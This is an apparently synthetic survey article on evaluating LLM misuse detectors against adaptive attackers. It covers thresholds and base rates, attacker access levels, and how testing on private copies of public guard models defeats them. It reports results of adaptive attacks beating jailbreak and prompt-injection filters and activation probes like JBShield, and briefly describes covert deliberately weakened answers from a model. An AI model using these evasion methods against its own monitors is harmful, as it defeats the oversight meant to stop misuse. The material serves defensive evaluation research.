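# Adaptive Evasion of LLM Misuse Detectors

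## What a misuse detector does

A misuse detector labels prompts, outputs or whole exchanges with a language model as misuse or not. Companies that offer these models to the public run detectors alongside them, chiefly to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of these people know a detector is there and can mount an adaptive attack, which they build or select using the responses of the detector or of a stand-in for it. A detector that does well against careless users may do much worse against adaptive attacks. How much worse depends partly on ordinary engineering choices the provider makes before any attack.

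Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around this training with jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested the company's model, Claude, on new jailbreak attempts seeking chemical-weapons information. Claude refused 14% of them on its own and over 95% with two detectors added, one for inputs and one for outputs. Both figures come from automated evaluations, so they are a much better guide to performance against roughly known kinds of jailbreak than against a person who works patiently to evade the detectors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also take the view that current refusal training techniques are not robust enough to be used alone.

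A separate detector is also easier to repair than the guarded model, the language model whose use it monitors. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new detector by the end of the month that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new detector also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

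### From prompt to verdict

When a user sends a request to a chat assistant, an input check examines the prompt before the model responds. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, this check is itself a language model. Its developers trained it to block harmful requests and prompts that set up a code for the answer, since a check that sees only the output might be unable to interpret a coded answer. The input can include material the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results.

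If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer, and an output check runs as the text streams to the user. Sharma and colleagues' version estimates at every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the stream once an estimate exceeds a set limit. Small delays matter because the user may already have read whatever was streamed before the stop. During a bug bounty that Anthropic ran on an early version, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 further tokens after the detector had fired. Investigators found that the detector had worked and that this error explained one participant's report, which had at first looked like a universal jailbreak (a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain).

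When the detector flags an exchange, the provider can block it, send the request to a weaker model, or let the answer through and log the exchange for someone to review.

A detector can take several forms. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe; Llama Guard, which anyone can download, is the best-known example. An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to decide whether a text breaks a policy, either with no worked examples (zero-shot) or with a few (few-shot). Sharma and colleagues started with LLM judges and moved to fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning let them fix weaknesses systematically and could reduce the computation needed.

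An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text. These activations are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token as it predicts the next word. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the guarded model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little cost. Kramár and colleagues put the saving over a language-model classifier at a factor of more than 10,000. A judge as capable as the guarded model could double the cost of serving each request.

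An exchange classifier reads the output together with the prompt that produced it. The name describes the detector's input, not how it was built, so this category overlaps with the others. For example, the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a fine-tuned small Claude model, so it is also a guard model.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

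Guard models and probes usually compute a score and flag an item if the score exceeds a threshold. (The LLM judges that Kramár and colleagues tested returned only a verdict, so an operator could adjust them only by rewording their instructions.) The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, use the complement of the true-positive rate, the evasion rate, which is the probability that the detector fails to flag a harmful output at a fixed false-positive rate. The false-positive rate has to be fixed because a detector could otherwise reach an evasion rate of zero by flagging everything.

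Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything, and a better detector's curve bends further towards the corner where it flags all harmful items and no harmless ones. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number, equal to the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

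AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to running one, because it averages over thresholds that no provider would use. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1% can use only the leftmost thousandth of the ROC plot, where two detectors with the same AUROC may differ greatly. Researchers planning for deployment therefore fix the false-positive rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their detectors would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Aremu and colleagues calibrate their thresholds to a 1% false-positive rate on harmless data before any attack begins, then keep them fixed. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of both kinds of error, weighting false positives in traffic unrelated to cybersecurity most heavily.

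### When misuse is rare

When harmful exchanges are rare, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and the detector catches 90 of them, it also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and about 15% of its flags are correct.

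| False-positive rate | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 190 | 47% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | about 590 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 10,090 | 0.9% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the table fixes the number of misuse cases caught at 90. A looser threshold would let the detector catch more, but it would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, just under 1% of its flags would be correct.

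That share is the detector's precision, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Write π for the fraction of exchanges that are harmful, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is tiny, the false-positive term makes up most of the denominator. In the example at 0.05%, catching all the harmful exchanges instead of 90 raises precision from 15% to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate raises it to 26%.

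*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the same argument to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson thought staff would soon learn to ignore such a system. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, drew on research into the control of plants such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm once half its alerts are false.

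Recent measurements show that precision falls when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that search an AI agent's record of actions for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117, so knowing the attack rate is not enough to predict precision. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, which inflates precision considerably. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), the precision of GPT-4.1 as a judge of hidden manipulation also collapsed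 once manipulative outputs made up only 5% of the total.

Small test sets also can't establish that a false-positive rate is very low. A detector that flags none of 300 harmless items could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 10,000 false flags in the example above. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless items with no false flags. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, accounts for this uncertainty by calculating precision from the pessimistic end of each confidence interval, a practice worth copying.

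Providers have good reason to set a high threshold, so that the detector flags only exchanges with high scores; Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic. But a high threshold makes evasion easier, because an attacker only has to get a harmful exchange to score below it, which does not require making the exchange look innocent. Each time the provider raises the threshold to spare harmless users, the detector also misses some harmful exchanges it used to catch. These may be few on ordinary test data, but an adaptive attacker searches for them.

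Providers don't have to accept this trade, and Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5. It set the cybersecurity detectors to flag some requests it knew were probably benign, which it calls the safety margin, so that an attacker who got slightly past the detectors' threshold would still be making harmless requests. At launch, the biology detectors flagged almost every biology query. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and a flag was also less disruptive for users than an outright refusal because they still got an answer from a weaker model.

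Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the detector, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Changing the threshold moves a detector along its ROC curve, while retraining can improve the curve itself. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally flags harmful content and research with both harmful and beneficial uses, but does not say how much harmful content it misses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction came from missing more harmful content.

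### Blocking and silent monitoring

Blocking a request can stop the immediate harm, but the user also learns that something was wrong with the request. When a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the reply with that model's name. An attacker can therefore see whether each attempt got through, then reword it and try again. In biology and two other categories, Anthropic charges for refused requests even when the refusal comes before any output, with the stated aim of disrupting coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It presumably chose these categories because its false-positive rates are lowest there, and charging people for the detector's mistakes would be hard to defend.

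Silent monitoring doesn't tell users when they have been flagged. The user receives the harmful answer, and the provider learns of it afterwards, if at all. Aremu and colleagues list its uses as reviewing successful attacks, responding to incidents, and strengthening the model against later attempts. In their analysis, the attacker gets no feedback from the detector, so repeated queries do not make any one of them more likely to go unnoticed. This protection is weaker if the attacker can practice on their own copy of the detector.

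The two modes also place different demands on the threshold. When the system blocks exchanges, its errors affect users, and the false-positive rate measures that effect directly. At a rate of 0.05%, it interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000, which users may tolerate even though only 15% of the blocks are correct. In silent monitoring, errors take up reviewers' time instead, so precision matters. A small team can read 590 flagged exchanges to find 90 cases of real misuse, but it will not read 10,090 to find the same 90.

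Some interventions fit neither description. When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that researchers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible. According to its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by users, while a hidden one can aim at a narrower target and produce very few false positives. This is sound engineering, at least until attackers start comparing answers. But users cannot report false positives they don't notice, so a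 provider that hides its interventions loses one of the better ways to find out how many mistakes it makes.

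## What an adaptive attacker knows and can learn

Attackers can learn more about a detector when it visibly blocks their requests than when it monitors them silently. They can also learn about it without setting it off, because providers often publish how their detectors work and some use guard models that anyone can download.

### When an attack counts as adaptive

Aremu and colleagues define an adaptive attack by how the attacker builds it. They consider a family of detectors that share one method and differ only in a secret key, and the provider runs one of them. An attack is adaptive if the attacker, while preparing it, queries any detector in the family and uses the returned score or decision to write the attack or choose it from a set of candidates; otherwise it is non-adaptive. An attack prepared this way using the attacker's own detector from the family is therefore adaptive, even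 if the attacker never queries the provider's.

An attack that adjusts only to the guarded model's refusals is not adaptive. Someone who rewords a request until the model stops refusing has learned about the model, but not whether the detector would flag the answer. The same jailbreak can therefore be used in either an adaptive or a non-adaptive attack. For example, trying known jailbreaks and keeping the ones that produce harmful answers is non-adaptive, but it becomes adaptive if the attacker also discards the ones that a detector flags.

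In a live product, a user who gets no answer may not know whether the model refused or a detector intervened, and so may not know which one they are adapting to. A notice that names the safeguard, like the one in Anthropic's apps, makes clear which it was.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an earlier paper on image classifiers, used a broader definition. It calls an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of how the defence works. Suppose an attacker reads that a check sees only the model's output, and asks for the answer in code. This attack is adaptive under the 2018 definition but not under Aremu and colleagues' definition, because the attacker never queried the detector. The narrower definition is easier to apply, because an evaluator can check the record of an experiment to see whether the attacker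 used a detector's output. But it puts an attacker who has studied the documentation in the same class as one who has never heard of the detector.

Under both definitions, an attack is adaptive only with respect to a particular defence. If developers change the defence after testing it, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires a new attack that takes the changes into account. By that standard, Anthropic's result for its new Fable 5 detector concerns a non-adaptive attack, because Amazon's researchers found their technique before that detector existed. The result shows that Anthropic blocked that technique, but gives little indication of how long someone would need to find another.

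### Three levels of access

A no-box attacker knows the detection method but cannot query the deployed detector. A black-box attacker knows the method and can query the detector. A white-box attacker also has the detector's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and can compute its output for any text. Aremu and colleagues designed their detector against no-box attackers and make no claims about attackers who can query it.

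How much an attacker learns from black-box access depends on what the system returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see a model's scores from those who see only its final output. This distinction also matters for detectors. If a detector returns a score, the attacker can tell whether a small change brought the text closer to passing, even if the text still fails. An attacker who sees only whether the text passed needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

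| Access | What the attacker has | What the deployed detector reveals | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | The method | Nothing | Silent monitoring with a private detector |
| Black-box | The method, and the ability to submit text | A verdict, sometimes a score | Visible blocking |
| White-box | The method and the parameters | Nothing the attacker can't already compute | A detector whose parameters have leaked |

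The provider partly determines an attacker's level of access to the detector. Blocking makes every account holder a potential black-box attacker, while silent monitoring keeps them at no-box as long as flags have no consequence they can notice.

The meanings of these labels vary between sources. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a black-box attacker as one who has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to submit queries. That attacker knows less about the method than the no-box attacker of Aremu and colleagues, but can see more of the detector's responses. NIST calls the levels in between gray-box, for example where the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. It treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box category. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a detector is "robust to black-box attacks" without knowing what the attacker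 knew about the method and what each query returned.

### Testing against a copy

A surrogate detector is a copy or imitation of the deployed detector that the attacker can test against in private. For a public guard model the copy is exact, because the model is a fixed function that gives a text the same score on a rented machine as on the provider's servers. Every provider that runs the model unchanged also uses the same cutoff between safe and unsafe, so an exchange that passes the attacker's copy will pass all of them. An attacker who has never queried the deployed detector is still formally a no-box attacker, but in practice has everything a white-box attacker would.

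Setting a secret threshold helps the provider only a little, because the attacker's copy of the detector returns scores, and the attacker can look for exchanges that score far below any plausible threshold. Fine-tuning the public detector on private data helps more, since the attacker's copy is then only an approximation. The detector is deterministic, but the guarded model usually samples its words at random, so its answer in the real attack may differ from the one that passed the attacker's test.

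The provider never sees the attacker's private testing because it doesn't run on the provider's systems. Failed attempts on those systems usually warn the provider by leaving flagged exchanges, which reviewers can read and developers can use to retrain the detector. After private testing, the first attempt the provider receives is the finished attack, which the detector labels harmless. Aremu and colleagues point out that the provider then has nothing to patch because it doesn't know misuse took place.

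Besides the detector, the attacker needs the guarded model, or something close to it, to find out whether a request produces a harmful answer. Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the base model, which is reasonable when the provider hosts an openly released model such as Qwen or Kimi. If the guarded model is private, the attacker must develop the jailbreak partly on the provider's service, where the real detector also checks each harmful answer. A public guard model is a weaker choice than a private one, but if the language model behind it is private, the attacker still can't develop the whole attack out of the provider's sight.

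When the detector itself is private, the attacker can train an imitation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured how well this works against detectors of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. To simulate an attacker who knows how the defender trained a detector but has neither the detector nor its data, they split a training set in half and trained one version on each half. They then tested whether attacks built against the first version also worked on the second. For one detector, 98% did, the same rate as with no detector present. For another, which used the activations of the classifier's inner layers, much as an activation probe uses a language model's, 84% did, rising to 98% when Carlini and Wagner allowed larger changes to the images.

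That setting favored the attacker. The two halves came from the same data, and real attackers rarely have training data as good as the provider's. Images are also easier to adjust than text because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Still, the experiment shows that keeping the parameters private doesn't guarantee protection. Two detectors that learn the same task from similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. Aremu and colleagues found that the surrogates they trained transferred well to an ordinary probe but much less well to a detector with a secret key.

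Their tests of guard models, by contrast, probably understate the problem. They used a smaller Qwen guard model as the stand-in for both Llama Guard and a larger Qwen guard model, although an attacker could have downloaded the exact detector in either case.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers assume that the attacker knows the method because methods are hard to keep secret and hard to replace. The idea comes from military cryptography. In 1883, Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. One was that the system should not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applied to the tables, codebooks and machines, but not to the key. If many officers carried the codebook, any engagement involving one of them could expose it. The key had to be short enough to memorise and easy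 to change.

Kerckhoffs thought it essential that correspondents could change the key at will, but he called this a deceptive advantage that an army shouldn't count on during a long campaign. He also noted that once the enemy has deciphered one message, they can immediately read every other message they intercept in the same key. An attacker gains a similar advantage when many providers share a guard model, because a single successful search works against all of them.

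*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each decision can meet both conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows the output without the offset can subtract it from the observed output to recover the secret.

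The parameters of a private detector meet both conditions poorly, because replacing them means retraining and each visible block reveals a little about where the threshold lies. Most detectors have no other secret. An evaluator therefore shouldn't credit the detector with robustness that would disappear after a leak. As Carlini and colleagues put it, robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but the reverse doesn't hold. A provider still has reason to keep its parameters private, since secrecy slows the attacker, and NIST describes full knowledge as a very strong assumption whose main use is to test the worst case.

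### What happened when researchers attacked with knowledge

A detector can catch nearly every attack by someone who doesn't know about it and still give almost no protection against someone who does. Carlini and Wagner tested ten image detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One detector caught 98.5% of the attacks by someone who didn't know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector into account, their attacks evaded it every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger. Five of the ten detectors made informed attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

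They also recommended that researchers report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, the setting that Aremu and colleagues use.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then bypassed all thirteen defences they selected from leading machine-learning conferences, although most had passed adaptive tests by their own developers. In most cases, the attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to that of a model without the defence. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

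The original tests had often failed because developers took an attack that beat some earlier defence and ran it against their own without considering what would have to change. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known tools, but no single strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be carefully tailored to each defence. The researchers chose the thirteen defences to cover different ideas rather than at random, but they fixed the choice before knowing the results.

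An evaluator can satisfy any definition of an adaptive attack, including the one in Aremu and colleagues, by running an off-the-shelf attack that consults the detector. That attack may still be weak, and if it fails, the reader learns only that this particular attack failed. Evaluators who report robustness therefore need to describe how much effort went into the attack and what else they tried, as well as whether the attack was adaptive.

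Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defences for language models, and judged that evaluation was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Many developers tested only against fixed lists of old jailbreaks. The study covered twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material a model reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For two defences that rely on how the developer words the model's instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. Those two contain no detector, so an attack only had to make the model follow the planted instruction.

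Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, rather than how much effort that would take. A provider also cares about the effort, because a defence that takes an expert a month to break still deters many people, even though it counts as broken.

### One attempt and many

How much a detector's misses are worth to an attacker depends on how often the guarded model produces a harmful answer at all. The evasion rate covers only harmful outputs. The attack success rate covers all attempts, and is the share that both yield a harmful output and pass the detector. So

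attack success rate = share of attempts that yield harm × evasion rate.

If 30% of attempts produce harmful output and 80% of those outputs go unflagged, 24% of attempts succeed. Another system could reach the same 24% with a model that produces harmful output in 80% of attempts and a detector that misses 30% of it. The two systems would need different fixes. Readers have to check which rate a paper reports, because Aremu and colleagues label the evasion rate "ASR" (attack success rate) in their tables. By that measure, the first system would have an ASR of 80%.

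Now suppose the attacker can try repeatedly, the attempts are independent, and flags have no consequence. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%.

Suppose instead that the first flag ends the attacker's access, and that the detector flags only harmful outputs. Each attempt then has a 24% chance of success, a 6% chance of a flag and a 70% chance of producing nothing harmful, in which case the attacker tries again. The first harmful output either succeeds or gets flagged, and the detector misses it 80% of the time. The chance of success within n attempts is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), which rises toward a limit of 80%.

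| Attempts | Flags have no consequence | First flag ends access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | 94% | 78% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Retries help the attacker in the right-hand column get past the model's refusals, but they don't improve the odds against the detector. Aremu and colleagues use this setup in their threat model, where the attacker wins if the first harmful response goes unflagged and loses otherwise.

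The gap between the columns is much wider for a good detector. If it misses only 20% of harmful outputs, an attacker who can make a hundred attempts without penalty still succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time. If access ends at the first flag, the chance of success is at most 20%. An attacker who needs several harmful answers also does worse, even against the weaker detector. When the detector misses 80% of harmful outputs, five in a row get through about 33% of the time.

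Assuming that attempts are independent is convenient but often inaccurate. If the detector either always misses a given strategy or always catches it, and misses 80% of strategies, then ten free attempts with one strategy succeed only 78% of the time. A black-box attacker who learns from each flag may do better than the table shows, because their evasion rate rises over successive attempts. An attacker who can open a second account after losing the first raises the maximum success rate from 80% to 96%, if the two tries are independent.

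Ending access at the first flag would also shut out many of a provider's heaviest honest users. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user who has 1,000 exchanges has about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once, again assuming independence.

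## Guard models and filters with a fixed decision rule

A guard model learns during training to tell unsafe text from safe, then applies the same rule to every input until someone retrains it. Many commercial and open-source filters work the same way. An attacker can therefore keep testing texts against a rule that doesn't change.

### From labelled examples to a score

Developers build guard models and filters by fine-tuning a language model, already trained on ordinary text, on examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. Llama Guard takes the policy's categories of harm and the exchange to classify as input, and learns to predict "safe" or "unsafe" as the next word. Smaller filters often use BERT, an older language model that processes a whole passage at once and doesn't write text. Developers add a final layer to BERT that produces one number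 for each label.

Both designs produce a raw number u for "unsafe" and another, v, for "safe". The detector converts the difference between them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v))).

The score is 0.5 if the two numbers are equal, 0.88 if u is larger by 2, and 0.12 if u is smaller by 2. The usual default is to flag anything that scores above 0.5.

During training, each example carries a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.01 if that probability was 99%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over the examples, so the model becomes accurate on texts that resemble them. Training does not directly control how the model scores other texts, which can include new attacks, because developers can only collect attacks that somebody has already found. The three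 openly available filters that Nasr and colleagues tested differed slightly in size and training data, but all were BERT-based classifiers that their developers had trained on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks.

### Why a fixed boundary favours the attacker

The provider needs every harmful text to score above the threshold, because an attacker needs to find only one that scores below it. The evasion rate on a test set measures how common such texts are among examples like those in the set, but not how hard they are to find.

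Suppose a detector misses only 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen wordings of a harmful request, an evasion rate of 0.1%. Someone who tests 3,000 independent wordings on a private copy of the detector still has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it misses.

AUROC can hide the problem. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that AUROC measures how well a detector ranks harmful texts above harmless ones in a fixed collection, whereas an attacker changes individual texts until their scores fall below a particular threshold.

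Moving the boundary to catch more attacks also produces more false positives, because some harmless texts score almost as high as harmful ones. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. A detector called HSF, which attaches a small classifier to the guarded model's last layer, flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts but 32% of these. When Zhang and colleagues added similar prompts, labelled as harmless, to HSF's training data, it flagged 27% of the alarming but harmless prompts, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 38% to 23%. The same change reduced the share of attacks caught by another detector, SaP, from 73% to 41%. However, three of the seven earlier detectors they tested flagged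 alarming but harmless prompts about as rarely as ordinary ones.

If a detector's boundary is fixed, some harmful texts probably score below the threshold, but an attacker needs one that also gets a useful answer from the guarded model. Rewording a request until it passes the detector may make it useless to the attacker. Only experiments can show how often a reworded request both passes the detector and gets a useful answer.

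### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest set of such experiments, using four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's parameters to calculate which changes to a text would help the attack succeed. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. Automated search generates variations of an attack and keeps the promising ones. In human red-teaming, people try to break the system. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

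| Approach | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the model's instructions | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model against known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
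| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection. A prompt injection attack succeeds if the model follows the planted instructions and no detector stops it. The Data Sentinel figure is instead the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's, which was about as high as with no defence. The researchers followed each defence's original tests where they could, so the table doesn't rank the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can also be fooled.

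MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Its developers had trained it on attacks they generated beforehand, and the adaptive attacks differed enough from those to get past it.

MELON is easier to evade for an attacker who knows how it works. It runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since only planted text could have caused them. It therefore misses planted instructions that take effect only in the first run. The search found some of these by chance and succeeded 76% of the time. It found them more reliably once it had MELON's paper and code.

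The four filters most closely resemble misuse detectors. Three of them failed against more than 90% of attacks. PIGuard did better, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time, which is high. The automated search had generous access, since it received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict after every attempt. Still, participants in the competition found hundreds of successful attacks on the filters, and people succeeded in every case the researchers tried, even with limited information and feedback. On a selected subset, the participants collectively beat all the defences, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. That comparison favours the people, since a defence counted as beaten if any one participant succeeded.

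These filters mainly look for prompt injection, so the figures apply to misuse detectors only by analogy. The two kinds of detector share a design, a training recipe and a fixed boundary. But a planted instruction can look like an ordinary office request, and it is an attack because the user didn't write it. Nasr and colleagues say that many of the successful texts looked harmless in this way, and that a filter couldn't flag them without raising a false-positive rate that was already higher than the other defences'. By contrast, an answer that explains how to make a weapon usually has to contain the explanation, so a detector that reads outputs has more evidence to use. Aremu and colleagues' tests, in which they attacked Llama Guard and a Qwen guard model through a stand-in, are closer to the misuse case.

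Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they are easy to add to an existing system and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### An anomaly detector that flagged nothing

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid relying on examples of known attacks. Their detector learns only what safe answers look like inside the guarded model and flags answers that differ.

It takes the guarded model's activations at the last token of an answer and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a list of 16,384 features. Only a small number of these features are active for any one text. The developers group about 200,000 safe examples into between 50 and 200 clusters and keep the features that are active most often. The score for a new answer is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster:

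score = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|,

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the new answer, μⱼ is its average strength in that cluster, and the sum covers the features they kept.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on six models. On Llama 3 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.937 and caught 46% of harmful examples at a 5% false-positive rate. On the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B, its AUROC was 0.762 and it caught 29%. The detector doesn't need labelled unsafe examples, but it caught far fewer harmful examples than a simple classifier trained on them, which caught 91% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.

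The developers then ran a published jailbreak attack on both models, using 50 harmful requests. The attack produced harmful answers to 49 of them on Llama (98%) and 47 on Qwen (94%), and the detector flagged none of these answers. If the detector had caught them at the rates above, it would have flagged about 22 on Llama and 13 on Qwen.

Chen and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but it was non-adaptive under Aremu and colleagues' definition because it targeted only the guarded model's refusals and never used the detector's score. They attribute the failure to the fixed boundary, saying that any defence is at a disadvantage when the attacker moves second, but nothing in the attack pushed answers below the threshold. A simpler explanation is that the detector misses this kind of jailbreak altogether, perhaps because it reads only the last token and the answers end much as ordinary answers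 do. The developers don't claim that the detector is robust against attackers who know about it. They do claim that it can catch new attacks that aren't aimed at it, and this result counts against that claim.

The detector also had trouble with unfamiliar harmless text. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the harmless text from two datasets that weren't in its training data, depending on the guarded model. Chen and colleagues reduced this to at most 4.1% by adjusting the scores separately within each cluster. The adjustment used labels for 1% of the new harmless text and 1% of the unsafe text (about 3,000 examples per model). That is far fewer unsafe examples than a guard model would normally need, but the detector was supposed to work without any.

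### JBShield and the rule that needed two signals

JBShield also reads the guarded model's activations, but it measures how closely they line up with two directions. The "toxic" direction comes from comparing activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" direction comes from comparing activations for jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a new prompt only if both measurements reach their thresholds.

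JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 0% of the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) notes that the original paper didn't describe those attacks in detail and that no code for them was public. Derya and Sunar designed their own attacks, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of both the guarded model and JBShield.

An attack that only suppressed the model's refusals succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield flagged nearly all of the prompts. When Derya and Sunar made the attack also lower the toxic signal, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations and 53.4% in the best one. These rates leave out requests for which the attack never produced a finished prompt. Over all 100 requests in each test, the average was about 43% and the best was 47%.

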